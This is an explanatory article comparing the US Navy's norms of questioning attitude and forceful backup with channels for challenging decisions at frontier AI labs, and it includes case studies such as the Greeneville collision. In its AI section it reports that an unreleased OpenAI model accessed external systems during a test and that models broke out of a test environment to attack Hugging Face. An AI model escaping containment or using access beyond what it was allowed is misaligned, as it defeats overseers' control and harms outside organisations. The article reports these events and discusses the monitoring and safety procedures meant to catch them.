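# Forceful backup and questioning attitude: the US Navy's duty to challenge superiors, compared with speaking up in AI labs

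## Who can see an error on a submarine and in an AI lab

The United States Navy teaches two norms, questioning attitude and forceful backup, to the sailors and officers who run its nuclear reactors. Questioning attitude means that a person who sees something unexpected or unclear must ask about it and understand it before going on. Forceful backup means that anyone who sees a colleague or superior making an error must say so plainly and persist until somebody corrects it. Both norms can conflict with military obedience, but they are useful because the person best placed to notice a mistake in a reactor plant is often not the person in charge of it.

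The same difficulty arises at frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An engineer may notice that a model under test is behaving dangerously while the executives who will decide on its release are unaware of it. The engineer's options depend on how the company divides up its decisions, much as a sailor's depend on the chain of command.

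### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from reactor design to disposal. The Navy set it up in August 1948 under Hyman G. Rickover, then a captain and later an admiral, who ran it for more than 33 years. The office now belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it looks after the machinery and selects and trains the people. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which comprises the office and its network of laboratories and shipyards, reports 97 reactors in operation. A small headquarters staff makes all the major technical decisions and keeps its own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to monitor work. Directors serve for a long time. Houston (2024), the admiral who is now director, told a Senate subcommittee that he was in the first year of an eight-year tenure.

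Headquarters control extends to individual operators. Enlisted recruits spend 24 weeks studying theory at Nuclear Power School, then another 24 on a moored training ship or at a land-based prototype, where they must qualify on a working reactor. Officers follow the same route with harder coursework. Everyone qualifies again after joining a ship's crew. Rickover wanted operators to understand both what to do and why, and a crew that understands the plant has some basis for objecting to an order about it.

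The safety record is the usual argument for copying the Navy. Williams (2026) reports in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that the Navy has gone more than 179 million miles without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed human health or the environment. Williams, a former submarine officer who now heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, credits Rickover's perfectionism. Some credit must also go to the equipment. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes its reactors as small, relatively uncomplicated and stable enough to withstand operational disturbances without immediate action by the operator. Because the Navy also relies on careful selection and a year of schooling, nobody can tell from the record how much the habit of speaking up contributed.

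### The watch team

A watch team is the group on duty running a ship or its reactor, and each member is called a watchstander. On a submarine, the reactor watch centres on a small control room that sailors call maneuvering. An engineering officer of the watch, usually a junior officer, is in charge. Enlisted operators sit at the panels, typically a reactor operator, an electrical operator, and a throttleman who controls the steam to the main engines. Other watchstanders take readings among the pumps and turbines. The U.S. Navy (2026) job standard for submarine reactor control operators covers the equipment that moves the control rods, the reactor's protection and alarm systems, and the instruments that measure plant conditions. A separate standard, the U.S. Navy's *Electricians Mate, Nuclear Power (EMN)* (2026), covers the electrical operator's work.

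The engineering officer of the watch runs the engineering watch section and follows the orders of the commanding officer and the engineer officer, who heads the department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Engineering Officer of the Watch*. These training slides are for surface ships, but the submarine arrangement is the same in outline. The officer of the deck, who is directing the ship at that moment, orders the speed. If a breakdown prevents the engines from carrying out an order, the engineering officer of the watch must immediately tell both the officer of the deck and the engineer officer, according to *EOOW Responsibilities*, also from the Federation. A reactor operator therefore has one immediate superior a few feet away and can reach several more by telephone.

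In Power Magazine's *Principles-Based Operations*, Derek Meier, a former Navy reactor operator, describes the supervisors in maneuvering, the room where the reactor is controlled, as recent college graduates with far less experience than the sailors under them. An operator who has watched one panel for years may know its quirks better than the officer does, and a sailor standing beside a pump can hear a bearing fail before any gauge in maneuvering moves. The officer has a wider view of the plant but relies on these sailors for much of that information.

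Someone fresh from school may well notice an oddity that experienced submariners have stopped seeing, and has the same duty to speak up as everyone else, but has the least standing to make others listen. According to The War Zone's *Nukes, Nubs And Coners*, crews treat every new arrival, officer or enlisted, with contempt until that person qualifies in submarines, normally within 12 months. The U.S. Navy, however, tells sailors in its statement of core attributes that the most junior teammate may have the best idea.

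### The principles that nuclear sailors learn

Meier's first instructor, a chief petty officer, drilled the class in seven "watchstanding principles":

- Integrity: be honest and reliable in training, operation and maintenance, whether or not anyone is looking.
- Level of knowledge: understand the plant and your job in it, and keep learning.
- Procedural compliance: follow the written procedure exactly, and have a faulty one formally changed instead of working around it.
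- Formality: use standard terms and repeat instructions back, so that nobody acts on a misheard order.
- Questioning attitude: when something looks unexpected or unclear, ask and find out before going on.
- Forceful backup: when a colleague or superior is making an error, say so and keep on until it is put right.
- Ownership: treat the condition of the whole plant as your business, beyond your own station.

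The list varies by source. Drilling Contractor (2013) printed a six-item version for the oil industry. The Chief of Naval Air Training's *Principles of Operational Excellence*, written for aviators, leaves out ownership and adds risk management. In that version, questioning attitude applies when a person senses or knows that something is not right, but forceful backup applies only when the person knows it. In the second part of Power Magazine's *Principles-Based Operations*, Meier writes that a sailor who only suspects a problem is still obliged to provide forceful backup. The difference matters to junior people because they will seldom be certain.

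DVIDS's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Adm. Rickover Principles* gives a separate set of principles under Rickover's name. These cover how to run the whole programme and include conservative design, strong central technical control and a refusal to tolerate deficiencies.

In the slides *Technical Culture & Safety*, Mosquera (2004), an official at Naval Reactors, argued that everyone must feel responsible for the whole, and that safety should not be mainly the concern of an oversight group. The worry was that workers who see safety as another department's job will stop looking for trouble themselves. Naval Reactors has plenty of central oversight, and Mosquera was hardly arguing for abolishing it. Mosquera also wanted a single identifiable person to be responsible for any given matter.

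### Who works in a frontier AI lab, and who decides

AI labs have separate safety departments but nothing quite like a submarine's watch. Researchers and engineers write the code, build the tasks a model trains on, and read samples of its output. The leaders of a training run set its aims and schedule and make most day-to-day decisions about it. A safety team tests the model for dangerous abilities and builds systems to monitor it. Job titles and the division of work differ between companies, and one person may do several of these jobs in a year.

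Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. This leaves the decision with executives who are also responsible for revenue and release dates, rather than with the risk specialists. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the group's advisory role and lists "employee escalation" among the ways a safety incident may come to light, along with automated monitoring, user complaints and press enquiries.

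The 2025 framework dealt mostly with release. It required safeguards during development only if a model reached "Critical", the highest danger level. That came to look inadequate in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began rewriting the framework and added monitoring that raises computing costs by about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

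OpenAI's guidelines for training followed on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation is modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. After the training team completes the safety case, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time allowed, training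 pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it announced them.

AI labs release a model in two steps, first to their staff and then to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A worried employee may need to reach different people at each step.

Written procedures are also an incomplete guide to who decides. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. This account comes from *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang [杨], 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting.

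In a lab, as on a submarine, junior people usually see the raw evidence first. When a model passes a safety test, the advisory group sees a score in a report. The engineer who ran the test may know that the monitor was down for half of it, or may have read a transcript in which the model appeared to guess that it was being tested. Each summary passed up to management leaves something out, and the people writing the summaries have a schedule to keep. In a submarine's maneuvering room, the operator and the officer can look at the same panel, but a lab executive may make a decision weeks after the test and several meetings later, without having seen the log file that would have changed it.

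### Question, challenge, escalation and whistleblowing

People who talk about "speaking up" can mean any of four acts. The examples below are invented.

| Act | What the speaker does | On a submarine | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about something unexpected or unclear | A reactor operator asks the officer of the watch why coolant temperature is drifting at steady power | An engineer asks the leader of a training run why the monitor has logged no alerts since midnight |
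| Challenge | Tells a person with authority, at the time, that an order or action appears wrong | The operator tells the officer, "That is the wrong valve" | The engineer tells the leader that the run should not continue with the monitor down |
| Escalation | Takes the concern past an immediate superior to someone with more authority inside the organisation | The operator goes to the engineer officer | The engineer writes to the head of safety |
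| Whistleblowing | Reports wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel or to an outside body | A sailor reports falsified reactor logs to an inspector general | The engineer reports the unmonitored run to a state regulator |

Questions and challenges are easy to confuse because nervous people phrase challenges as questions. An operator who is sure that the valve is wrong may ask, "Is that the valve you want, sir?" The officer can answer yes in good faith and carry on. A challenge disputes the order itself and is useful only while there is still time to stop. Escalation takes longer and strains relations with the immediate superior, who can see that the speaker did not accept the answer. Whistleblowing is slower still and usually comes after the event. The speaker's protection then depends on the law and on who receives the report.

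One real case fits several of these categories. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn that monitoring during tests of the newest models was inadequate. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The e-mails were a challenge because they went to people who could have changed the tests while they were under way. They were also an escalation if the two employees had managers below executive rank. The pair later became whistleblowers by telling the New York Times, anonymously, that the company had added no further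 safeguards after their warning.

According to Yang, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them. These two employees were able to get their warning to the company's top executives in time for them to act on it, but the executives put the release date first.

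## How the Navy makes challenge a duty

In the nuclear Navy, a watchstander who sees something wrong must ask or object, and the officer who hears the objection must resolve it before the work continues.

Boot camp teaches recruits to follow their leaders' orders without question, as Derek Meier, the former reactor operator, recalls in Power Magazine, and nuclear training then teaches them not to run a reactor plant that way. Rickover thought it dangerous to obey someone blindly just because that person had served longer. A crew that respects knowledge more than length of service should find it easier to take a junior operator's objection seriously.

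### Questioning attitude

Meier writes that a question can begin with just a hunch and may concern things outside the operator's own area. A reactor operator who hears an odd noise from a pump on somebody else's rounds therefore has to mention it.

People notice an oddity only if they were expecting something else. *Learning from a zero-incident industry*, by a retired Navy commander named Burnham, lists four questions that crew members should keep asking about every operation: what is the worst that could happen, what is most likely to go wrong, what the first signs would be, and what they would do about it. The answers give the watchstander a prediction to compare with the instruments. Suppose the throttleman opens the throttles to speed up the ship. The engines draw more steam, which carries off more heat, so the reactor operator should see the coolant temperature dip and reactor power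 rise to match. If the temperature dips when nobody has touched the throttles, the operator has to find another cause. A sailor who did not know how steam flow affects temperature would have no reason to question the dip.

The design of the alarms helps too. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange (2003), a comparison of the Navy's submarine programmes with NASA's human spaceflight, contrasts naval plants with the commercial reactor at Three Mile Island, which had an accident in 1979. More than 50 alarms were already active there before the accident began, and another 100 then went off. Naval Reactors limits alarms to those that need a response from the operator, and the crew must tell the commanding officer about any unexpected alarm that they cannot clear. An operator whose panel is normally quiet has an easier time spotting what is new. (The comparison rests on meetings with Naval Reactors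 staff, and one of the office's own officials helped to verify it. It is a better guide to how the office intended things to work than to how often they did.)

Some questions can be answered quickly while work continues, but others require it to stop. Admiral Frank Bowman, who directed Naval Reactors at the time of the comparison, wanted crews to follow procedures strictly and to stop and rework the job if conditions did not match them. A ship at sea may need its engines at any moment, so stopping will often mean holding at the current step rather than shutting down the reactor. During reactor tests in a shipyard, if readings are abnormal or unexpected, the engineering officer of the watch must promptly put the plant in a safe condition and then notify the shipyard's test engineer.

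The test engineer and the members of the Joint Test Group can also stop a shipyard test. The group's members come from the shipyard, the ship's crew, the laboratory that designed the plant and the local office of Naval Reactors. Any of these people may act on a condition that is only "potentially unsafe", without first proving the danger. The group's decisions must be unanimous, so a single member can also hold up a test by withholding approval.

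Restarting work requires more people to agree than stopping it does. Under Meier's rule, the supervisor must make sure everyone agrees that the team has dealt with the problem. If the procedure itself is at fault, Burnham writes, nobody may depart from it without formal approval from the chain of command. The strictest rule, as of 2003, applied when a Naval Reactors representative ordered a training reactor shut down. Its operators could not restart it until they had explained the problem and the remedy to the Director, a four-star admiral, and he had agreed. Lesser hazards, such as a worker without fall protection, did not go to the admiral.

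Meier warns that supervisors may have to spend time answering hundreds of questions that uncover no real problem. He thinks the patience is worthwhile because the people asking become better operators, and one of them may eventually catch a serious fault.

### Forceful backup

Published definitions of the two norms overlap, and they differ on how sure a person has to be.

| Source | Questioning attitude | Forceful backup |
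|---|---|---|
| Chief of Naval Air Training | Speak up, ask and investigate on sensing or knowing that something is not right | Speak up, ask and act on knowing that something is wrong |
| Meier, in Power Magazine | Anticipate what each action will do, and follow up a hunch | Anyone who knows or suspects a problem must say so and may force the matter; the supervisor must resolve it before going on |
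| Burnham | Ask what could go wrong, how it would first show, and what to do | Be ready to support a shipmate, and give orders audibly so that others can step in |

The air training command uses the word "act" only for people who know that something is wrong. A student pilot with only an uneasy feeling must still speak up, under the heading of questioning attitude, so this version is closer to Meier's than it first appears. But under the command's wording, the feeling justifies only questions and inquiries. Meier puts more of the burden on the supervisor, who cannot proceed until the suspicion has an answer. His version suits a reactor plant, where there is usually time to find out. There may be no time in an aircraft on final approach, and a trainee who acted on every suspicion could cause an accident.

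It is not established when either phrase entered Navy use. Rickover's 1979 statement of his management principles uses neither. The list of Naval Reactors' principles for good work in the 2003 comparison with NASA includes "Freedom to Dissent" but neither phrase. Burnham (2013) uses both and traces the culture to the early nuclear fleet, but says the names of its six pillars are what people call them "now". The wording still varied four years later. In *I Have the Deck*, Patten (2017) quotes the navigator of the aircraft carrier Nimitz, whose list of principles has "watch team backup" instead of "forceful backup". The practice may be much older than its names, and it would be a mistake to credit Rickover with the slogans.

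### Repeating orders aloud

People have to hear an order before they can correct it, and Burnham describes two habits that make this possible. Officers never give orders in hushed tones, and the person receiving an order must read it back word for word before touching any of the plant's controls.

Reading back catches an order that the operator has misheard. If the officer says "shut valve five" and the operator repeats "shut valve nine", the officer can correct it before anything moves. It works less well when the order itself was wrong, since the operator may just repeat the mistake. Sometimes the officer notices the error on hearing the order in another voice. Otherwise, someone else nearby has to catch it. An electrical operator who knows that a mechanic is working on valve five has now heard the order twice, and has a second or two to speak up before the other operator reaches the switch.

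The habit of repeating and confirming things also makes speaking up less conspicuous, because a correction comes in the same tone of voice as other remarks. The officer's tone matters too. Wilmington, a bridge officer whom Patten interviewed, tries not to get angry with sailors on watch because they might start to second-guess themselves.

### An order that the procedure does not allow

Naval Reactors classifies most of its technical requirements, so the procedure and the people in this example are invented. A submarine's crew is starting the reactor before leaving port. Two instruments measure reactor power, and the procedure forbids the reactor operator to withdraw the control rods further unless their readings agree. One reading is lagging behind the other. The submarine should have left twenty minutes ago, and the engineering officer of the watch orders the operator to keep withdrawing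 rods.

The operator expected the two readings to rise together and has already noticed that they didn't. Normally the operator would repeat the order and carry it out, but this time the operator leaves the rods where they are and says, "Sir, the procedure requires both instruments to agree before I withdraw rods, and the second one is reading low." The officer can now check both the rule and the reading.

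An officer who had overlooked the second instrument will probably cancel the order at this point. Or the officer may have a good answer, such as a change to the procedure that the chain of command approved that morning and that the officer can produce. In that case the operator was mistaken, the concern is settled and the start-up continues. Meier advises supervisors to deal only with the concern at the time and leave any gap in the sailor's knowledge until later. Somebody else in the room may have had the same question and been afraid to ask it.

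The case is harder if the officer replies that the second instrument has been unreliable all week and repeats the order. The officer may be right about the instrument. That would be a reason to repair it or to ask for a change to the procedure, but it does not amount to formal approval. So the operator objects again, more firmly, and recommends a specific action: "Sir, I recommend that we stop the start-up and call the engineer." Repeating an objection is worthwhile even without new information, because an officer preoccupied with the departure time may not have taken in the first one. The electrical operator and the throttleman, who have heard the whole exchange, have the same duty to object, and one of them may well join in.

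If the officer still insists, someone must call the engineer officer, and then the captain. The officer should preferably make the call, so that both the officer and the operator can give their side. If the officer refuses, the operator should call. None of the published definitions prescribes these steps or specifies how many objections must come before the call. The steps follow from the duty to persist and the ship's chain of command.

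The mildest thing the operator can do alone is leave the rods where they are, which is safe in this case. According to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, Naval Reactors designs its plants so that operators have time to respond to trouble and back each other up. A minute's argument in maneuvering will rarely do any harm. If reactor power began to climb unexpectedly, the operator would have to take whatever immediate steps the emergency procedure assigned to that station, and tell the officer while doing so. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, based on observation of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, found that even men at the lowest levels could make important decisions.

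That still falls well short of a general right to overrule an officer. Meier says plainly that forceful backup does not excuse insubordination. The published definitions also give no guidance to an operator whose superiors have all heard, understood and rejected the objection.

In this example the engineer agrees with the operator. A technician repairs the instrument, the officer gives the order again, the operator reads it back, and the start-up resumes. The ship leaves late. Afterwards the people involved meet for what the Navy calls a critique, to establish what happened while memories are fresh, without assigning blame. A separate meeting on root causes usually follows the most significant events.

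### What the person above must do

Forceful backup would soon fail if officers punished or merely tolerated it. Meier says supervisors must ask their subordinates for criticism. They must also explain why a concern is or is not correct and how to continue, so it isn't enough to acknowledge the concern and carry on.

Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article in which Admiral Rickover described his methods to other government managers. He required key people throughout the programme to send him regular reports directly, describing in plain English the problems they had found, what they were doing about them, and what help they needed from him. He dismissed "management information systems" as gimmicks for managers who would not make the effort. He also wanted an independent source to check his own work.

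The last of Rickover's nine rules was to face the facts. He wrote that managers naturally hope things will work out, especially when they have spent years on a project and feel they own it. He expected them to make the needed changes anyway, whatever the delay and expense, and to "kill" their own project if necessary. In 2004, Mosquera similarly advised managers to pay close attention to bad news, fix small problems before they grow, and make sure they understand the answers to the hard questions they ask.

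According to an opinion piece in the National Board Bulletin, Rickover "demanded" bad news. Its example is his 1953 test of a land-based duplicate of the reactor for Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. The reactor ran well for the first few hours, and he could have declared success, but he decided to keep it running for four days, as long as a voyage to Ireland would take. Halfway through, the plant began making loud and worrying noises. Much of his team wanted to stop, but he insisted on finishing because he thought it better to discover a fatal flaw on land than at sea. When engineers took the plant apart, they found that the reactor had behaved properly and the drive train needed work. A board of admirals was deciding at the time whether to force him into retirement, so a public failure could have ended his career.

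The story shows that Rickover wanted to know the worst about his machine. But it is awkward evidence for a culture of challenge, because his subordinates objected that a test was becoming dangerous and he overruled them. They had good reason to object, although he turned out to be right about the reactor.

A submarine officer who had worked with Rickover since the 1940s gives a harsher account of him in the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990). Rickover claimed to enjoy technical argument, but he alone had the final say, and people who were slow to realise this tended to lose their jobs. He ruled by fear and invective. His representatives in shipyards and factories wrote weekly reports for him alone, and people there called them "Rickover's spies".

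Fear usually makes people hide problems, but Rickover's system seems to have countered this by making problems hard to hide. A shipyard manager who expected the resident representative to report a bad weld had reason to report it first. This explains why defects reached Rickover, but not why anyone would tell him he was wrong. His successors relied on more formal arrangements for that kind of challenge.

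### Letters to the Director

By 2003 the private reports followed a set schedule. According to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, captains of nuclear-powered warships wrote to the Director of Naval Reactors every quarter, and every month while their ships were in for maintenance. The heads of the field offices at laboratories and shipyards, their technical assistants, and the general managers of the main contractors wrote every two weeks. Many of the managers one level below the general managers wrote every four weeks. The field office heads and the contractors also talked to the Director privately at least every two weeks.

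The Director therefore has several independent accounts of the same events. If a pump on a submarine under repair keeps failing, the captain may mention it in the monthly letter, the field office may report it in the same fortnight, and the contractor that supplied the pump may give its own explanation. Anyone who leaves the pump out has to consider that the others may report it.

Colleagues are supposed to know about letters to the Director. Staff and contractors who write them must also discuss the subject with the headquarters engineers responsible for it, and line managers learn that somebody is reporting a problem. Headquarters is small enough for this to work. It had about 380 people in 2003, and 25 section heads reported directly to the admiral, with generally no more than two technical levels below them.

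Naval Reactors also sorts problems by severity into three orders, and the ship's captain must report any in the first order in writing, directly to the Director. Crews report much smaller things too, including mistakes by individuals. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed more than 1,700 of some 12,000 reports from the programme's land-based prototype reactors in 1991. They found mostly trivial events such as blown fuses, loose wires and slips during training. This is better evidence than the Navy's own description of its culture, because outsiders read the records. The review shows that people reported many small errors they could have kept quiet about, but not how many others went unreported.

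The Exchange records that people anywhere in the organisation can report problems to the Director. But the regular letters come from captains and managers, so a reactor operator's worry normally reaches Washington only if the captain includes it in a letter, if it leads to a reportable event, or if the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board hears it when interviewing the crew during its annual inspection. These routes are all too slow when an operator sees that someone has the wrong valve.

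### Written dissent, and what happens when there is none

Most of Naval Reactors' decisions concern designs and procedures, and there is time to argue about them on paper. First, engineers at a laboratory or another contractor write a recommendation. They must include any dissenting opinions and explain why they did not follow them. If a dissent concerns reactor safety, they must discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.

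At headquarters, the responsible engineer drafts a reply and circulates it to everyone whose agreement it needs. Staff call this "tissuing" the letter. Each reviewer must be satisfied that the action is sound in their own speciality and suitable overall. Someone who receives only an information copy can ask for more reviewers. A pink copy goes to the admiral, who can put the letter on hold.

When reviewers and the author disagree, they first try to settle the matter themselves, and then involve their section heads. If that fails, those who object write a dissent, and the admiral considers it alongside the proposed action. He can decide the question or order more study. Minority opinions are effective because the admiral reads them in the dissenters' own words before he decides. The reactor safety section takes part on the same terms as the others and has no special veto, in keeping with the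 idea that every engineer is responsible for safety.

Rickover also tried to stop rank from settling technical arguments. Naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes so that an ensign who is the expert on a material can argue with a captain who is not.

When nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers at Naval Reactors are responsible for making sure somebody examines it critically. Bowman said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Rickover had wanted staff who could produce "clear, forceful arguments for opposing viewpoints as well as for their own". He also wanted important issues put in writing, because a weakness that people miss in conversation becomes obvious on the page.

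Requiring a manager to find an objection, or assigning a colleague to argue the other side, helps people who have doubts but have not voiced them. They can speak up more easily when a manager asks "What is wrong with this?" than when the manager asks "Does everyone agree?" However, the manager may find only a weak objection, and the assigned colleague has less at stake than someone who believes the opposing view.

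From 1996 a Naval Reactors laboratory ran a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 after engineers had warned against it. By 2003 more than 5,000 people in the Naval Reactors programme had taken the seminar. The instructors explained how the seal in the booster rocket failed, then led a discussion about why managers must seek out minority opinions. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session on 15 May 2003, three and a half months after NASA lost a second shuttle.

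### The Columbia board's comparison

The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but the programme's managers did not authorise them. Chapter 7 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines the organisational causes and presents Naval Reactors as one of three programmes NASA could learn from.

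The board credited Naval Reactors, whose leaders encouraged "bad news", with communicating problems quickly through more than one channel and insisting that people air minority opinions. The board's interviews showed that people had difficulty getting dissenting opinions up through NASA's hierarchy, although the agency had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns. The engineers who assessed the foam strike had the right expertise, but they had a vague charter and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. Those managers had decided that the foam was a maintenance matter long before any analysis began. They spent at least as much time enforcing the rules of the hierarchy as finding out why anyone wanted a picture of the shuttle.

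NASA also had a duty to challenge, at least on paper. Its first briefings to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this description did not reflect reality.

The board's main remedy was to put technical requirements in the hands of engineers with as much say as the programme managers, who have to worry about cost and schedule. It believed that Naval Reactors already had this separation. According to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, however, Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding and the subject of the exchange's first volume (2002). SUBSAFE's programme managers have to get approval from engineers outside their own line of command. At Naval Reactors, the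 technical section heads and project officers are separate people, but they all report to the Director, who makes the final decision. Much therefore depends on the Director and on his eight-year term, which gives him little reason to hurry.

Caution is also warranted because a shuttle can go from a small fault to catastrophe much faster than a naval reactor, so its crew and engineers have less time to hear a dissent. The board also had help from people who knew the Navy's programme from the inside. The Naval Reactors Historical Association names five, including Mosquera, who served on the board's independent analysis and support team. Their experience made them worth consulting, but they were hardly neutral.

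*Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (Bierly and Spender, 1995) argues that a submarine's safety comes from both its rules and its culture. The podcast Talking About Organizations quotes its thesis that "culture interacts with and supports formal structure and thereby produces high reliability". On this view, the dissent procedure at Naval Reactors is useful because its engineers expect one another to object, and they keep objecting because the procedure puts their view in front of somebody who can act on it. NASA's anonymous reporting system lacked this cultural support. However, Bierly and Spender argued from personal experience of the work, and the Navy's safety record is not enough to establish whether they are right. Some naval crews with the same rules and training have failed to challenge an officer in time.

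## When naval crews stayed silent

The nuclear submarine force teaches its people to object to mistakes, but some have seen a mistake and said nothing. On USS Greeneville in 2001, sailors trusted a popular captain more than their own instruments. On USS Santa Fe two years earlier, an officer passed on an order he knew the ship could not carry out. On USS Hampton and at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, sailors kept quiet about one another's dishonesty.

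### USS Greeneville and the Ehime Maru

On the afternoon of 9 February 2001, the submarine Greeneville shot to the surface nine miles south of Oahu, Hawaii, and tore open the hull of the Ehime Maru, a Japanese ship used to train high-school students for the fishing industry. The ship sank within ten minutes. Nine of the 35 people aboard died, including four students.

Three American admirals, with a Japanese admiral as adviser, held a court of inquiry and reported their findings in *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville* (Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001). Civilian investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published their *Marine Accident Brief* in 2005. Both teams had data from a recorder on the submarine, so they could compare the crew's memories with the instrument readings.

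Greeneville had gone to sea that day only to entertain 16 civilian guests. The captain, Commander Scott Waddle, had held command for almost two years. Lieutenant (junior grade) Michael Coen was officer of the deck, in charge of the ship's movements. Coen had qualified for the job the previous June, and the ship had since spent four months in a shipyard. Petty Officer Patrick Seacrest, a 14-year veteran, was the fire control technician, who works out the position, course and speed of other ships. ("Fire control" refers to aiming weapons.)

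A submerged submarine normally finds other ships by listening for them. The sound gives a ship's direction, or bearing, but not its distance. To estimate distance, the submarine holds a steady course for about three minutes, then turns and holds a new course for about as long, while the crew watches how fast each bearing changes. A nearby ship's bearing usually changes quickly, while a distant ship's hardly changes. But the bearing also stays nearly constant when two vessels are about to collide.

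Sonar operators picked up the Ehime Maru at 12:32, about 20 nautical miles to the north, and labelled it S-13. Seacrest at first assumed that it was approaching, his usual precaution. At about 12:58 he changed his estimate to show it moving away, but the NTSB found that he had no analysis to support the change. The two vessels were heading towards each other. S-13's bearing barely changed for 40 minutes, and both Seacrest and the sonar supervisor thought it was a distant ship near the coast.

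The table compares the distance in Seacrest's system with the true distance, using the investigators' reconstructions.

| Time | Distance in the system | True distance | What people said or left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:14 | 15,000 yards, moving away | About 15,000 yards, approaching | Seacrest has stopped updating the paper plot of contacts and has told nobody |
| 13:25 | 14,000 yards, moving away | About 10,000 yards | The executive officer reminds Waddle of the time, and Waddle replies, "I know what I am doing" |
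| 13:31 | 14,000 yards, moving away | About 6,000 yards | Waddle gives Coen five minutes to reach periscope depth. Coen and the executive officer both think this hurried, but neither objects |
| 13:33 | 15,000 yards, moving away | About 5,000 yards | Waddle orders a turn after only 90 seconds on a steady course, and nobody asks for more time |
| 13:37 | 16,000 yards, moving away | About 3,000 yards | Waddle orders the ascent. The executive officer had expected another course change first, but says nothing |
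| 13:37:48 | 4,000 yards, approaching | About 2,500 yards | Seacrest enters a new estimate but does not report it |
| 13:40 | 3,000 yards, approaching | About 2,200 yards | Seacrest notices the short distance, decides that it must be wrong, and does not mention it |

Greeneville spent 66 seconds at periscope depth. Coen made three quick sweeps with the periscope and reported no close contacts. Waddle then took over, raised the submarine two feet for a better view and searched where he expected the ships to be. The sea was choppy, the air was hazy and the Ehime Maru was white, and he saw nothing. The Navy's procedure called for more than three minutes of searching, and Nathman and colleagues concluded that a proper search would have found the ship.

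Waddle then took the submarine down to 400 feet to demonstrate an emergency surfacing. At 13:42:25 the crew blew high-pressure air into the ballast tanks, with a guest and a sailor both holding the valves. Nobody could stop the ascent after that, and the submarine hit the Ehime Maru 50 seconds later.

### What Seacrest knew

Waddle's standing orders required the fire control technician to report any ship within 4,000 yards. Seacrest's new estimate reached that limit at 13:37:48, more than four and a half minutes before the surfacing began. Seacrest told the court he had not noticed the distance drop. He was concentrating on a newly detected ship, S-14, while setting up the periscope displays, and he felt rushed. Another qualified technician was in the room, but Seacrest did not ask for help.

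Seacrest said he first noticed the short distance at about 13:40, during the dive, which left more than two minutes to warn the captain. But Waddle had just looked through the periscope and announced that he could see no ships, so Seacrest decided that his own estimate was wrong and that S-13 was about 9,000 yards away. The recorder shows that he entered this correction, which gave the fishing vessel a speed of 99 knots, some 30 seconds after the collision.

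The recorder shows what was in the system, but Seacrest's testimony is the only evidence of when he read it. If his account is accurate, he had a measurement that disagreed with the captain but trusted the captain, so he did not knowingly hide a danger. By Meier's standard, a suspicion is enough reason to speak up, so Seacrest should have said, "Captain, I have S-13 at 3,000 yards," even if he expected the captain to have a good answer.

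He had some reason to doubt the figure. He told investigators that his estimates were wrong more than half the time, and that fire control could be no more accurate than the submarine's maneuvers allowed. The maneuvers that afternoon had been poor. But an unreliable estimate was a reason to take another measurement before surfacing.

### The objections that nobody made

The officers could have spoken up without knowing that a ship was near. They only had to tell Waddle that the crew needed more time.

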